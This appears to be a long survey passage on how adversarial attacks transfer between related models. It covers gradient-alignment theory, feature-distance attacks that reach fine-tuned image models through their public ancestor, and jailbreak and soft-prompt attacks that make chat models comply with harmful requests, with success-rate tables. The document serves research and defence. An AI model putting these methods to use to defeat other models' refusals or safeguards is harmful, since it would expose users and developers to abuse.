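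Demontis and colleagues tested how attacks transfer between models, using Android malware detectors and models that tell handwritten eights from nines. For the digits, they trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, attacked 1,000 test images, and repeated the experiment ten times. When a surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's, its attacks did a larger share of the damage a white-box attack would have done. Attacks from simpler, smoother surrogates generally transferred better, even when those surrogates had only a fifth of the training data.

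None of these models inherited weights from another, so the experiments support the claim that aligned gradients lead to transfer, but not the claim that a shared ancestor leads to aligned gradients. They are also correlational. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a more direct test with 16 pairs of small digit classifiers. The researchers trained eight pairs so that the two models' outputs responded to the pixels in parallel directions, and eight so that they responded in perpendicular directions. By the study's "relevant transfer" measure, the median success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

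### Why unrelated models do better than chance

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions have an expected absolute cosine of about √(2/(πn)), which here is 0.002. A random step therefore has about 0.2% of the effect of the best step, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. A step computed on a sibling model with r = 0.6 would have roughly 300 times the effect of a random step.

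Independently trained models fall in between. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of five image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The classifiers shared a task and training images, so they presumably learned to rely on some of the same patterns, which would explain the slight alignment.

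Even slight alignment between two models can be enough for an attack to transfer if the attacker may change the image a lot. When Liu and colleagues altered images to fool ResNet-152, one of the five models, ResNet-50's accuracy on those images fell to 25%. Random noise of about the same size left its accuracy at 78%. When they used a different method that made changes about a twentieth as large, ResNet-50 classified 87% of the images correctly.

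The straight-slope picture explains this pattern. If an attacker can make a change 25 times as long as the shortest one that would fool the target, a cosine of 1/25, or 0.04, between the change and the target's gradient is enough. The squared cosines between one gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so as many as 625 such directions could each have a cosine of 0.04. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues searched for sets of perpendicular attack directions to estimate the size of the space of transferable attacks in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017).

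Unrelated models can also have much better aligned gradients than Liu and colleagues' five models. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that separately trained models with the same architecture may have highly correlated gradients, and that attacks transfer less often as the gradients diverge. A high cosine similarity between two models' gradients is therefore not by itself evidence that they were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model.

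A low average cosine does not rule out transfer either. *FlyHack* (2026) compares models of the fruit fly's visual system with six conventional image networks. Conventional networks of the same size, trained from different random starts, had an average gradient cosine of −0.08. Yet 29% of attacks transferred between them when the size of each change was set by what the source model needed, and 50% when it was fixed. The fly models had a higher average cosine, 0.14, and transfer rates of 15% and 61%. The figures for the conventional networks are weak evidence, because they rest on only 24 attacks for each way of setting the size. But they show that which group has the higher transfer rate can depend on how large a change the attacker may make.

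*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that the cosine is also a flawed measure because it treats every pixel as an active contributor, although models trained to resist attacks suppress many of the less sensitive regions of an image.

### Larger changes and curved landscapes

The 80% figure holds only for steps small enough that the input landscape is nearly straight. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, deal with larger steps by limiting how sharply the landscape can bend. They call a model β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes its gradient by at most βd. It follows that a step of length ε along g₁ raises model 2's loss by at least

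ε‖g₂‖cos θ − βε²/2.

Suppose the cosine is 0.8, ‖g₂‖ is 2, β is 4 and ε is 0.5. The slope alone would give a rise of 0.8, but curvature could reduce that by up to 0.5. The rise is therefore at least 0.3, which might not be enough to change the model's answer.

Yang and colleagues prove limits on how often an attack transfers. Their main theorems concern targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong label. They count an attack as transferring only if both models classify the original input correctly and both give the chosen label to the altered one. The probability of this is at least

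C − k√(1 − S),

where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients for any input and label. C and k depend on the models' accuracy and smoothness and on how well the attack works against the surrogate. If two siblings had r = 0.6 or less everywhere, the square root would be at most 0.45, whereas perpendicular gradients would make it 1. But because S is a worst case, a single input at which the gradients point in opposite directions raises the square root to 1.41 and may wipe out the guarantee for every other input.

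There is also an upper limit on transfer:

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + T)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, T is the highest cosine between their gradients, and B is the largest size either gradient can reach. ℓ is either model's smallest loss for the chosen wrong label on unaltered inputs. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive.

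Suppose the average losses are 0.1 each, ℓ is 5 and εB is 1. With low curvature (βε² = 0.5), at most 8% of attacks can transfer if the gradients are identical, and at most 7% if they are perpendicular. With higher curvature (βε² = 2), the limit for perpendicular gradients rises to 15%. Two high-curvature models with perpendicular gradients therefore have a weaker guarantee against transfer than two low-curvature models with identical gradients, because gradients that are perpendicular at one point may align a short distance away.

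Yang and colleagues illustrate this with groups of models that vote together, although they used white-box attacks on the whole group. Under one strong attack on handwritten digits, groups trained only to have perpendicular gradients classified none of the digits correctly, while groups also trained for smoothness classified 93% correctly.

### Siblings with different tasks

The derivation assumed that both siblings have the same task, and so the same loss. To see what changes when they don't, split each model into the inherited layers, which turn an input into features, and the final layers, which turn the features into an answer. Let J be the matrix that describes how each feature responds to each part of the input, and let u describe how the task's loss responds to each feature. By the chain rule of calculus,

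g = Jᵀu.

Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model may have nearly the same J, but different tasks give them different u. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) expect this to make the cosine similarity between the pre-trained model's gradient and a fine-tuned model's gradient much lower than 1.

Shared features can still align the gradients if J amplifies some input directions much more than others. Suppose J multiplies changes in one direction by 10 and leaves changes in another direction as they are. One task has u = (1, 1) and a second has u = (1, −1), so they depend on the features in perpendicular ways. Their input gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. But if the second task has u = (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.98, and a change that hurts one model helps the other.

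An attack doesn't have to depend on the surrogate's task if it targets the model's features instead of its output. The attacker looks for a small change to the input that moves the surrogate's features as far as possible from their original values, which requires no label or task loss. If the siblings' inherited layers are still alike, the same change also moves the target's features a long way, so its final layers receive the wrong features whatever their task is.

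The method suits pre-trained models, which don't necessarily have an output layer to attack, as *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) notes. The paper attacks three image models and tests the altered images on versions fully fine-tuned on a different set of pictures. Attacks transferred more often when they pushed the altered image's features further from the original's.

Shifting the features does not guarantee a wrong answer, because the shift may be in a direction that the target's task ignores or even benefits from. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) similarly argues that researchers had barely verified whether such attacks affect downstream models.

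Fine-tuning also changes the inherited layers themselves. Xia and colleagues describe the effect for SAM, the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images. Developers who adapt it typically fine-tune the large image encoder and retrain the small output part from scratch, so the encoder is the part worth attacking. An encoder's overall response to its input is the product of its layers' responses. If two layers have responses A₁ and A₂ and fine-tuning adds E₁ and E₂, the descendant's overall response differs from the ancestor's by

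(A₁ + E₁)(A₂ + E₂) − A₁A₂ = A₁E₂ + E₁A₂ + E₁E₂.

More layers add more such terms. If each layer's response were a single number and fine-tuning raised each by 5%, the product over 12 layers would grow by 80%. In a real network the changes may partly cancel, but the example shows how small updates can add up to a large deflection of the attack.

Xia and colleagues measured this loss by comparing how far a standard attack moved the features in SAM and in its descendants. For photographs of camouflaged objects, which resemble SAM's original training data, the features moved almost as far in the descendant as in SAM. For medical scans and shadow detection, they moved much less. Feature attacks avoid the problem of different loss functions, but they still work best when fine-tuning has changed the encoder little.

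### The same function in different coordinates

Two models can compute the same thing and store it differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use this to separate attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation directly. They start with a network that computes H features, φ(x), and combines them with a list of output weights v:

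f(x) = v · φ(x).

A second network stores the features as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and uses the output weights Qᵀv. Its output is

(Qᵀv) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = v · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = v · φ(x).

The two networks give the same output for every input, so an altered input that fools one also fools the other, and to the same degree.

Suppose the attacker adds a change δ to the features instead. The first network's output changes by v · δ, but the second network's changes by v · (Qδ). The two changes agree for every δ only if Qᵀv = v. For example, suppose Q swaps two features and the first network's output depends only on the feature in slot one. The second network has that feature in slot two, so a change to slot one alters only the first network's output.

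The most effective δ of a given length points along v. Gupta and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

R = v · (Qv) / ‖v‖² = cos θ,

where Q is a rotation or reflection and θ is the angle between v and Qv. If Q is random, R averages zero and is negative half the time, in which case the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its expected size is about √(2/(πH)), or 0.012 for 4,096 features, a common width for language models. The chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

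The half of the proof about input attacks makes the strong assumption that the two networks give identical outputs on every possible input. Separately trained models agree, at best, on ordinary inputs. For models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, the gradient argument gives a separate reason to expect agreement near an ordinary input.

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on three kinds of model. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starts, and looked for a single change that would make the classifiers label 20 images of one class as another class. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked on other classifiers about as well as on the ones used to make it, or slightly less well. When they changed the output of an internal layer, the attack mostly failed to transfer. Changes at layer 1 transferred occasionally, perhaps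 because the classifiers' representations had diverged less there. Using up to seven classifiers to make the attack did not improve transfer.

The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. Eighty of these were optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried on other models of the same width. Across eight separately developed models, soft prompts that worked on the source model were overwhelmingly ineffective on the others. Chatbots accept only text, so an ordinary user can't enter a soft prompt, which makes this more a test of the theory than a practical threat.

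Soft prompts did transfer between models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-weight Llama 3 model on three different datasets for up to 800 steps and saved 13 versions. Soft prompts made for one version consistently worked on others, including versions trained on different data, and many worked as well as they did on the version they were made for.

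They also compared the representations that pairs of models computed from the same 100 texts. The average cosine was above 0.9 for the Llama relatives and below 0.05 for separately developed models. Centred kernel alignment instead compares how each model's representations of different texts relate to each other, so rotating all of a model's representations doesn't change it. It was above 0.99 for the relatives, but it also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. Those pairs seem to organise texts in much the same way but in different coordinates, which is the situation Q describes.

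The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning from one ancestor keeps Q close to the identity matrix, which leaves every feature where it was. This is an inference, because Gupta and colleagues measured how similar the representations were but did not estimate Q. The similarity is well supported for these 13 models, but they were fine-tuned for only 800 steps, and longer or more aggressive fine-tuning could rearrange the features more.

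The third test used 16 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each combines an image encoder, a language model and a projector that converts the encoder's output into the language model's format. A string of text optimised against two of these models succeeded on others at rates from 0 to 100%. It tended to work better on those with the same language model, but sharing an image encoder made little difference.

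Earlier studies had failed to transfer attack images between such models. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image affects the language model more like a change to its internal representation than like ordinary input. No two of the models they compared represented an image similarly just after the projector. The attacks did transfer when they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the representation that enters the language model. Two products built on the same language model may therefore share weaknesses to text but not to images if their developers trained the projectors separately.

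### Inherited fragile features

Another explanation for shared weak inputs is based on what models learn rather than how close their weights are. Image classifiers often rely on non-robust features. These patterns help predict the right label but mean nothing to a person, and a tiny change to the pixels can create or erase them. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) argue in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* that a model learns these features in pre-training and that models fine-tuned from it inherit them.

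They compared models fine-tuned from an ImageNet classifier with models of the same design trained from scratch, and attacked each model directly.

| Images | Trained from scratch: ordinary / attacked | Fully fine-tuned: ordinary / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% / 40.2% | 89.8% / 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 57.3% | 95.5% / 1.3% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 100.0% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 2.9% |

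The percentages are accuracies. On the letters, pre-training did not improve ordinary accuracy, and it turned a model that withstood almost every attack into one that failed under nearly all of them. Models in which only the last layer was new did even worse under attack, as one would expect if the inherited features cause the weakness.

Zhang and colleagues used universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model when added to almost any image, to trace the weakness to the ancestor. A universal perturbation made on the ancestor clearly harmed the fine-tuned models but barely affected those trained from scratch. In a separate test on the letters, a pattern made for the finished fine-tuned model already worked at the start of fine-tuning, before the model could have learned much from the new data. The pattern looked like noise to a person, but even without an image underneath, it made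 the fine-tuned model answer "A" with 100% confidence.

This is good evidence that descendants inherit particular weaknesses, but weaker evidence about the cause. The models trained from scratch were much harder to fool in general, so the ancestor's pattern may have failed on them because it was too faint. A fairer comparison would use models fine-tuned from a different ancestor, which should be about as fragile but would not have inherited the same weights.

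The two explanations also overlap. A model that relies on a faint pattern has an input gradient that points partly along that pattern, so models that rely on the same faint patterns will have similar gradients. Fine-tuning that moves the weights only a little is also likely to leave the pre-trained model's features intact. The explanations differ mainly on models that learn the same features without having nearby weights.

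Researchers could test this by pre-training two models on the same data from different random initial weights, then fine-tuning several descendants from each. If fragile features explain the transfer, attacks should transfer between the two families almost as easily as within them, because both pre-trained models would have learned from the same patterns. If nearby weights matter in their own right, attacks should transfer much better within a family, even when all the models are equally accurate and equally easy to fool directly.

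The explanation may also depend on the type of attack. A universal perturbation is designed to work on many images, so it favours patterns that the model treats as features in any image. An adversarial example made for one photograph may instead exploit a quirk of the landscape around that photograph. If such image-specific changes transfer between sibling models but have no effect when added to other images, similar local gradients explain the transfer better than shared features do. Zhang and colleagues tested inheritance with universal perturbations, so their results do not rule out this explanation for image-specific attacks.

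## Attacking image models through their public ancestor

An attacker who can't obtain a company's image model can sometimes attack it through its public ancestor. In most of the experiments below, the attacker alters an image using only the ancestor, then sends it to the descendant.

These models have a large inherited part, called the backbone or encoder, that turns an image into features. The developer adds a small part, called the head, that turns those features into an answer, such as the name of a flower. The attacker tries to shift the backbone's features, which can disrupt a descendant model whatever its task.

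### The feature-distance objective

Let B(x) be the features that the ancestor computes for an image x. A common version of the attack searches for an altered image x′ that makes

D(x, x′) = 1 − cos( B(x), B(x′) )

as large as possible, while changing no pixel by more than a small amount ε. D is 0 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. For example, if the original features are (3, 4) and the altered ones are (4, −3), D is 1. If the altered features are (6, 8), D is 0, because the cosine ignores length. Ignoring length makes sense here, because doubling every feature would double all the class scores of a simple linear head and leave the highest score highest.

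The formula contains no labels and no head, so the attacker can compute it on a downloaded copy of the ancestor, without querying the target or knowing its task. But the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the target gives.

### Early attacks on frozen layers

The first attacks of this type let the attacker choose the model's answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, studied descendants whose developers had frozen the first K layers and trained only the rest. Each layer in such a network receives only the output of the layer before it. If an altered photograph of a cat produces exactly the same output at layer K as a photograph of a dog, the model must therefore answer "dog", whatever the weights of its later layers. An exact match would usually require visible changes to the photograph, so Wang and colleagues looked for the closest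 match within a limit on visible distortion.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on models that recognise faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. Their face recogniser shows why developers freeze layers. With only ten photographs of each of 65 people, a model built on the public VGG-Face reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same architecture trained from random weights did little better than guessing. The basic attack assumes that the attacker knows the ancestor and which layers the developer froze, but they also developed ways to work out both from a few queries.

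Matching a dog's features requires a picture of a dog, but the attack in Rezaei and Liu's *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) needs only the public pre-trained model. In their survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), they write that a developer can defend against this attack with a classifier that considers the overall pattern of the features instead of just a weighted sum. *Headless Horseman* (2020) attacked classifiers without knowing what classes they used, and lowered the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 model by over 40%.

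### Relatives compared with unrelated models

Showing that ancestry matters requires a comparison with unrelated models. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison with small digit classifiers. The surrogate and the target learned different sets of handwritten digits. The two models were unrelated in one condition and siblings in another, and in a third the surrogate was the target's ancestor. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a sixteenth of its full range.

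| Relation between surrogate and target | Target's accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | above 80% |
| Siblings | 70.59% |
| Ancestor and descendant | 17.53% |

The study attacked only images that the target model classified correctly. On those images, attacks transferred less than 20% of the time between unrelated models, about 29% between siblings and about 82% from ancestor to descendant.

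When the researchers attacked models directly, the fine-tuned ones were more robust than those trained from scratch, so the descendants were not simply easier to fool in general. On one pair of datasets, accuracy under attack was 84.96% with fine-tuning and 50.86% without. This result seems to contradict the later finding by Zhang, Sang and colleagues that fine-tuned image models are much more fragile.

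The strength of the attacks may explain the conflict. The 2020 study used a single-step attack, which can miss weaknesses that a longer search would find. In the table's experiment, images made on the ancestor did more damage than images made directly on the target. A good white-box attack always does at least as well as a transferred one, because the attacker can also use the transferred images.

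Shared ancestry didn't always help attacks transfer. When the common ancestor was trained on handwritten digits and the siblings on digits with coloured backgrounds, attacks transferred less well between the siblings than between unrelated models, by the study's measure. Zhang, Song and colleagues suggest that the ancestor's training data was too different from the siblings'.

### Attacks that survive full fine-tuning

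Unlike freezing, full fine-tuning changes the layers that the attacker has studied. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, found that the layers nearest the input changed least. They therefore searched for a single pattern that would over-activate these early layers when added to any image.

The researchers made patterns for three ancestors and tested each on descendants fine-tuned for ten sets of pictures. With changes of at most 5% of the pixel range, the descendants' average error rates were 72.20%, 77.80% and 95.30%. The rates varied widely between sets. For the first ancestor, the error rate was 11% on one set and 95% on another.

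The strongest attack on the ancestor was not the strongest on its descendants. A standard method that targets a classifier's final answers caused errors on 88% of the ancestor's ImageNet pictures but only 44% of the descendants' pictures. The basic version of Ban and Dong's attack caused errors on 37% of the ancestor's pictures and 67% of the descendants'. An attacker who tests only on the ancestor could easily pick a method that works less well on the descendants.

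More fine-tuning did not necessarily reduce the inherited weakness either. On one image dataset, a fine-tuned model was most resistant after five passes through its training data, when it correctly classified 95.38% of ordinary images and 55.02% of altered ones. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy had risen to 97.01% on ordinary images but fallen to 28.96% on altered ones.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, assumed that the attacker has the encoder but not its pre-training data or the descendant's own data. They trained a generator to produce either a faint pattern for the whole image or a visible patch covering 3% of it, and tested encoders trained by fourteen methods. For encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, the average success rate for each method ranged from 67% to 83% with the faint pattern and from 91% to 95% with the patch. The faint patterns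 also worked on classifiers built on other encoders, which had learned by different methods or from different data, so part of their success didn't depend on inherited weights.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* returned to making a separate change for each image. It used the cosine objective on whichever layers of the ancestor were easiest to disturb. The average error rate was 93.11% on fully fine-tuned descendants, 95.22% on those with low-rank adapters and 95.32% on those with AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules beside the frozen layers. The attack also reduced an object detector's score from 51.5 to 35.6, and the score of a model that labels every pixel from 48.13 to 15.54.

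These error rates probably overstate what a real attacker could expect. Both *Downstream Transfer Attack* and Ban and Dong's study count every wrong answer on altered images, including mistakes the model would have made anyway. Both also report the best result from several settings, but an attacker who can't test on the target can't know which setting is best. The attacks may also work less well on larger models. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, the average error rate was 93.07% for a small model and 75.25% for a large one, but this trend is uncertain because the paper's tables give conflicting results for the medium-sized model.

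### One encoder against more than 20 systems

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of the idea in *As Firm As Their Foundations*. They attacked more than 20 systems built on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Developers use CLIP's vision encoder in very different products, and the tested systems covered four tasks: outlining objects, detecting them, writing captions and answering questions about images.

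Hu and colleagues used two public CLIP encoders with different architectures, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-L, to make the altered images, and never queried the targets. Their attack divides the image into patches and applies the cosine objective to each patch at every layer, so that no region keeps its normal features. It changed no pixel by more than 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The table gives some of the results. Higher scores mean better performance, and scores are comparable only within a row.

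| System and its encoder | Task | Unaltered images | Attack made on ViT-B/16 | Attack made on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-B | Outlining | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| ZSSeg, ViT-B | Outlining | 46.92 | 8.26 | 6.31 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | Outlining | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| Detic, ViT-B/16 | Detecting familiar objects | 51.10 | 20.12 | 15.37 |
| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 | Captions | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
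| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 | Questions | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

The best attack left the detectors with an average of 29% of their normal performance on types of object they had been trained to detect, and 14% on new types, for which they depend more on what CLIP learned. Question answering was affected least, keeping 67% of its normal performance. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because these systems can often guess an answer from the wording of the question. The systems also tended to make the same mistake. For example, one altered image led most of them to report a person who wasn't there.

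Attacking the encoder worked much better than attacking a finished segmentation model. Images altered to disrupt the output of one such model, SAN, lowered the score of another, CAT-Seg, from 57.4 to 38.8. Images made using only the ViT-B/16 encoder lowered it to 6.6.

### When the wrong encoder works better

A surrogate encoder with the same architecture as the target's was not always more effective. The segmentation systems ZSSeg and ZegFormer use ViT-B encoders but lost more performance to the ConvNeXt attack than to the ViT-B one, as did all five detectors that use ViT-B/16. The captioning systems used neither surrogate's architecture and still deteriorated. Hu and colleagues attribute this transfer across architectures to fragile features that different encoders learn from the same kind of pre-training.

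In this study, two encoders match if they have the same architecture, even if their weights differ. According to the appendix, the surrogates were trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions, whereas OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a private collection. A system built on OpenAI's weights would share no ancestor with the surrogates, even when the architectures match. Some attacks that appear to exploit a shared ancestor may instead have transferred between separately trained models.

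FC-CLIP, the segmentation system with a ConvNeXt-L encoder, provides a clearer comparison. Its developers froze the encoder. Hu and colleagues attacked the system using several surrogate models and a second set of images.

| Surrogate | FC-CLIP's score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.22 |
| ConvNeXt-L trained on captions | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-L trained on captions, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 1.56 |
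| ViT-B trained on captions | 34.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L trained only to classify ImageNet pictures | 40.40 |

The attack succeeded almost completely with the first surrogate, which probably has the same weights as FC-CLIP's encoder. A fine-tuned copy of that encoder worked nearly as well. When surrogates shared only FC-CLIP's architecture or only its type of pre-training, FC-CLIP kept more than half its normal score. This is good evidence that shared weights help attacks transfer, though it comes from a single system.

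To make attacks carry over better between different encoders, Hu and colleagues also randomly resized the image throughout the search, which discourages changes that work only at one scale. Images made on ConvNeXt-L lowered CAT-Seg's score on the same pictures from 46.17 to 23.34 with resizing, but only to 40.78 without it. FC-CLIP's score fell to almost zero either way.

### What information is worth to the attacker

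Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tried to measure how much knowing each fact about the target helps an attacker. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones on four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pets and flowers). They fully fine-tuned some classifiers. For the rest, they froze the backbone and trained only one or three new final layers.

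Each classifier then served as a target for surrogates trained from the same backbone, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. For example, a surrogate trained on different pictures than the target represented an attacker who knew the backbone but not the target's dataset.

Knowing the tuning mode (whether the developer had trained all the weights or only the final layers) helped the attacker most. The dataset came second, and the number of new layers mattered least. But this ranking depends heavily on the targets with frozen backbones, where attacks from sibling models worked almost as well as white-box attacks. Sibling attacks were much weaker on fully fine-tuned targets, where the attacker's other knowledge made almost no difference.

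The study's uncertainty results also suggest that the developer's choices matter more than the attacker's knowledge. Arakelyan and colleagues examined what affected the uncertainty of the targets' answers on altered images, using the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. It was 1,239 for the target's tuning mode and 0.5 for the surrogate's. For the target's dataset it was 1,184, compared with 5 for the surrogate's. The target's dataset also had a large effect on uncertainty for unaltered images, while its tuning mode had an effect only under attack.

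The "backbone attack" applied the cosine objective to the backbone itself, without training a surrogate. It did better than attacks built on almost all the sibling models and was nearly as successful as a white-box attack. Unlike the sibling attacks, it remained effective when the developer had fine-tuned the whole model.

### How strong the backbone result is

Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about how the developer trained the target. They tested this with one backbone, a ResNet-50 pre-trained with SwAV. They trained two matching sets of classifiers from it that differed only in batch size, the number of images processed in each training step. One set served as targets, and the other represented an attacker who knows everything about the training but doesn't have the target's weights. On average, the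 backbone attack did at least as well as attacks from the second set.

But the matching models came from the same SwAV backbone as the targets, so this attacker also had the backbone's weights. The experiment therefore compares attacking the ancestor with attacking a nearly identical sibling, rather than comparing an attacker who knows only the backbone with one who knows everything else. The attacks also had different aims, since one disturbed features and the other pushed a classifier towards a wrong answer. Attacking the sibling's features might have worked as well as attacking the ancestor's, or better.

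The result is still useful in practice because, in this experiment, training a sibling for the same task as the target gave the attacker no advantage over using the public backbone directly. The weight distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured had suggested that such a sibling might sometimes be a closer substitute for the target than the ancestor is.

The comparison with black-box attacks is weaker. The paper's abstract refers to strong black-box methods with "sizable budgets", but the experiments allowed only 10 queries to the target for each image. According to the paper's own literature review, such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000. The study therefore shows that the backbone attack beats black-box methods limited to 10 queries, but not that it beats those allowed thousands. A service might notice thousands of queries, whereas a backbone attack requires none before the attacker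 sends the finished image.

As in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, the success rates are calculated over the whole test set, so ordinary mistakes count as successes. For backbones pre-trained to colour black-and-white photographs, the average transfer rate was 88–90% on CIFAR-10 and 98–99% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time, so either the attacks reduced these models' accuracy to about chance or the models were poor to begin with. For the more capable SwAV backbones, the rates were about 50% and 68%.

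### Identical layers or only a shared start

These studies mix descendants with frozen backbones and descendants that were fully fine-tuned. A frozen backbone is an exact copy of the ancestor's layers, so it computes the same B(x′). The attacker therefore knows exactly how far the features will move and is uncertain only about how the head will respond. After full fine-tuning, the two backbones share only their starting weights. The same altered image may move the descendant's features less, as Xia and colleagues found with SAM, or in another direction.

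Some of the attacks are so effective because the target models have frozen layers. Wang and colleagues' argument that a match at layer K determines the answer works only for frozen layers, and FC-CLIP, which failed almost completely, also used a frozen encoder. Results from such targets show the risk of reusing a public component unchanged, but they provide little evidence about whether separately fine-tuned models keep similar input landscapes.

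The fully fine-tuned targets are a better test of whether a shared starting point is enough for an attack to transfer. The results from Ban and Dong and from *Downstream Transfer Attack* show that it can be, at least when the attacker targets the ancestor's features. Arakelyan and colleagues found the same for their backbone attack, but attacks on their sibling surrogates' answers lost much of their effectiveness when transferred. Such attacks can exploit changes from the sibling's own training that the target doesn't share.

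Full fine-tuning also protected some descendants much more than others. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, the average error rate under attack was only about two percentage points lower with full fine-tuning than with adapters. But when one ancestor, pre-trained with the DINO method, was adapted to read house numbers, the error rate was 37.09% with full fine-tuning, 78.00% with low-rank adapters and 90.28% with AdaptFormer. House numbers look little like the ImageNet photographs used in pre-training, so full fine-tuning may have had to change the features more.

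For fully fine-tuned models, the main results in Ban and Dong's paper and *Downstream Transfer Attack* mostly compare attack methods on the target's own ancestor, so they don't show how much less successful an attack would be if the attacker chose the wrong ancestor. The difference could be small in some cases, since two studies, one by Zhou, Hu and colleagues and the other by Hu and colleagues, found substantial transfer between different encoders.

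A high average success rate may also be of limited use to an attacker who has only one chance. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it almost impossible to predict reliably whether a particular altered image would fool an unseen model. This matters more to someone who has to get past a face-recognition gate on the first attempt than to someone who can send hundreds of images to a content filter.

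## Attack transfer between related language models

Researchers first studied attack transfer between language models using text classifiers, such as services that judge whether a review is positive. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) attacked services built on BERT without access to the models' weights. They queried a service, trained a copy to reproduce its answers, and made adversarial examples on the copy. These examples often fooled the original service, even when the copy had a different architecture.

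When a service and a copy trained to imitate its answers are both fine-tuned from BERT, attacks could transfer because the models started from the same weights or because the copy learned to imitate the service. Attacks also transfer from copies with a different architecture, which can't have inherited the same weights, so transfer doesn't require a shared pre-trained model.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied how transfer depends on a classifier's architecture, size, word embeddings and tokenization. They found a group of models whose shared adversarial examples fooled almost all the other classifiers. A high transfer rate between related models is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison with unrelated models.

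Recent work mostly concerns chatbots, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply anyway.

### Eight chat models and their descendants

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks made on a released chat model also work on models fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned eight released models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, separately on five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. Without an attack, both the released models and their fine-tuned versions refused nearly all of the harmful requests, so fine-tuning alone had not broken the refusals.

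The attack in this study is grey-box, with very limited access. The attacker has the ancestor's weights and knows that the target descends from it, but doesn't know the target's training data and can't query the target while preparing the attack. Some companies name the model they started from, and Tan and colleagues cite methods that identify a model's ancestor from its answers with over 90% accuracy.

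The main test used 100 harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers. The transfer success rate is the share of all 100 prompts that work on both the ancestor and the descendant, averaged over the five descendants. The table compares a standard attack with a guided one, which also uses the target's siblings to learn which prompts are likely to still work after fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

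| Ancestor | Standard attack, success on ancestor | Standard attack, transfer to descendants | Standard attack made with the descendant's weights | Guided attack, success on ancestor | Guided attack, transfer to descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 87 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 82 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 96 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 100 | 89.0 |
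| Qwen-7B | 48 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 92 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 64 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 100 | 67.2 |
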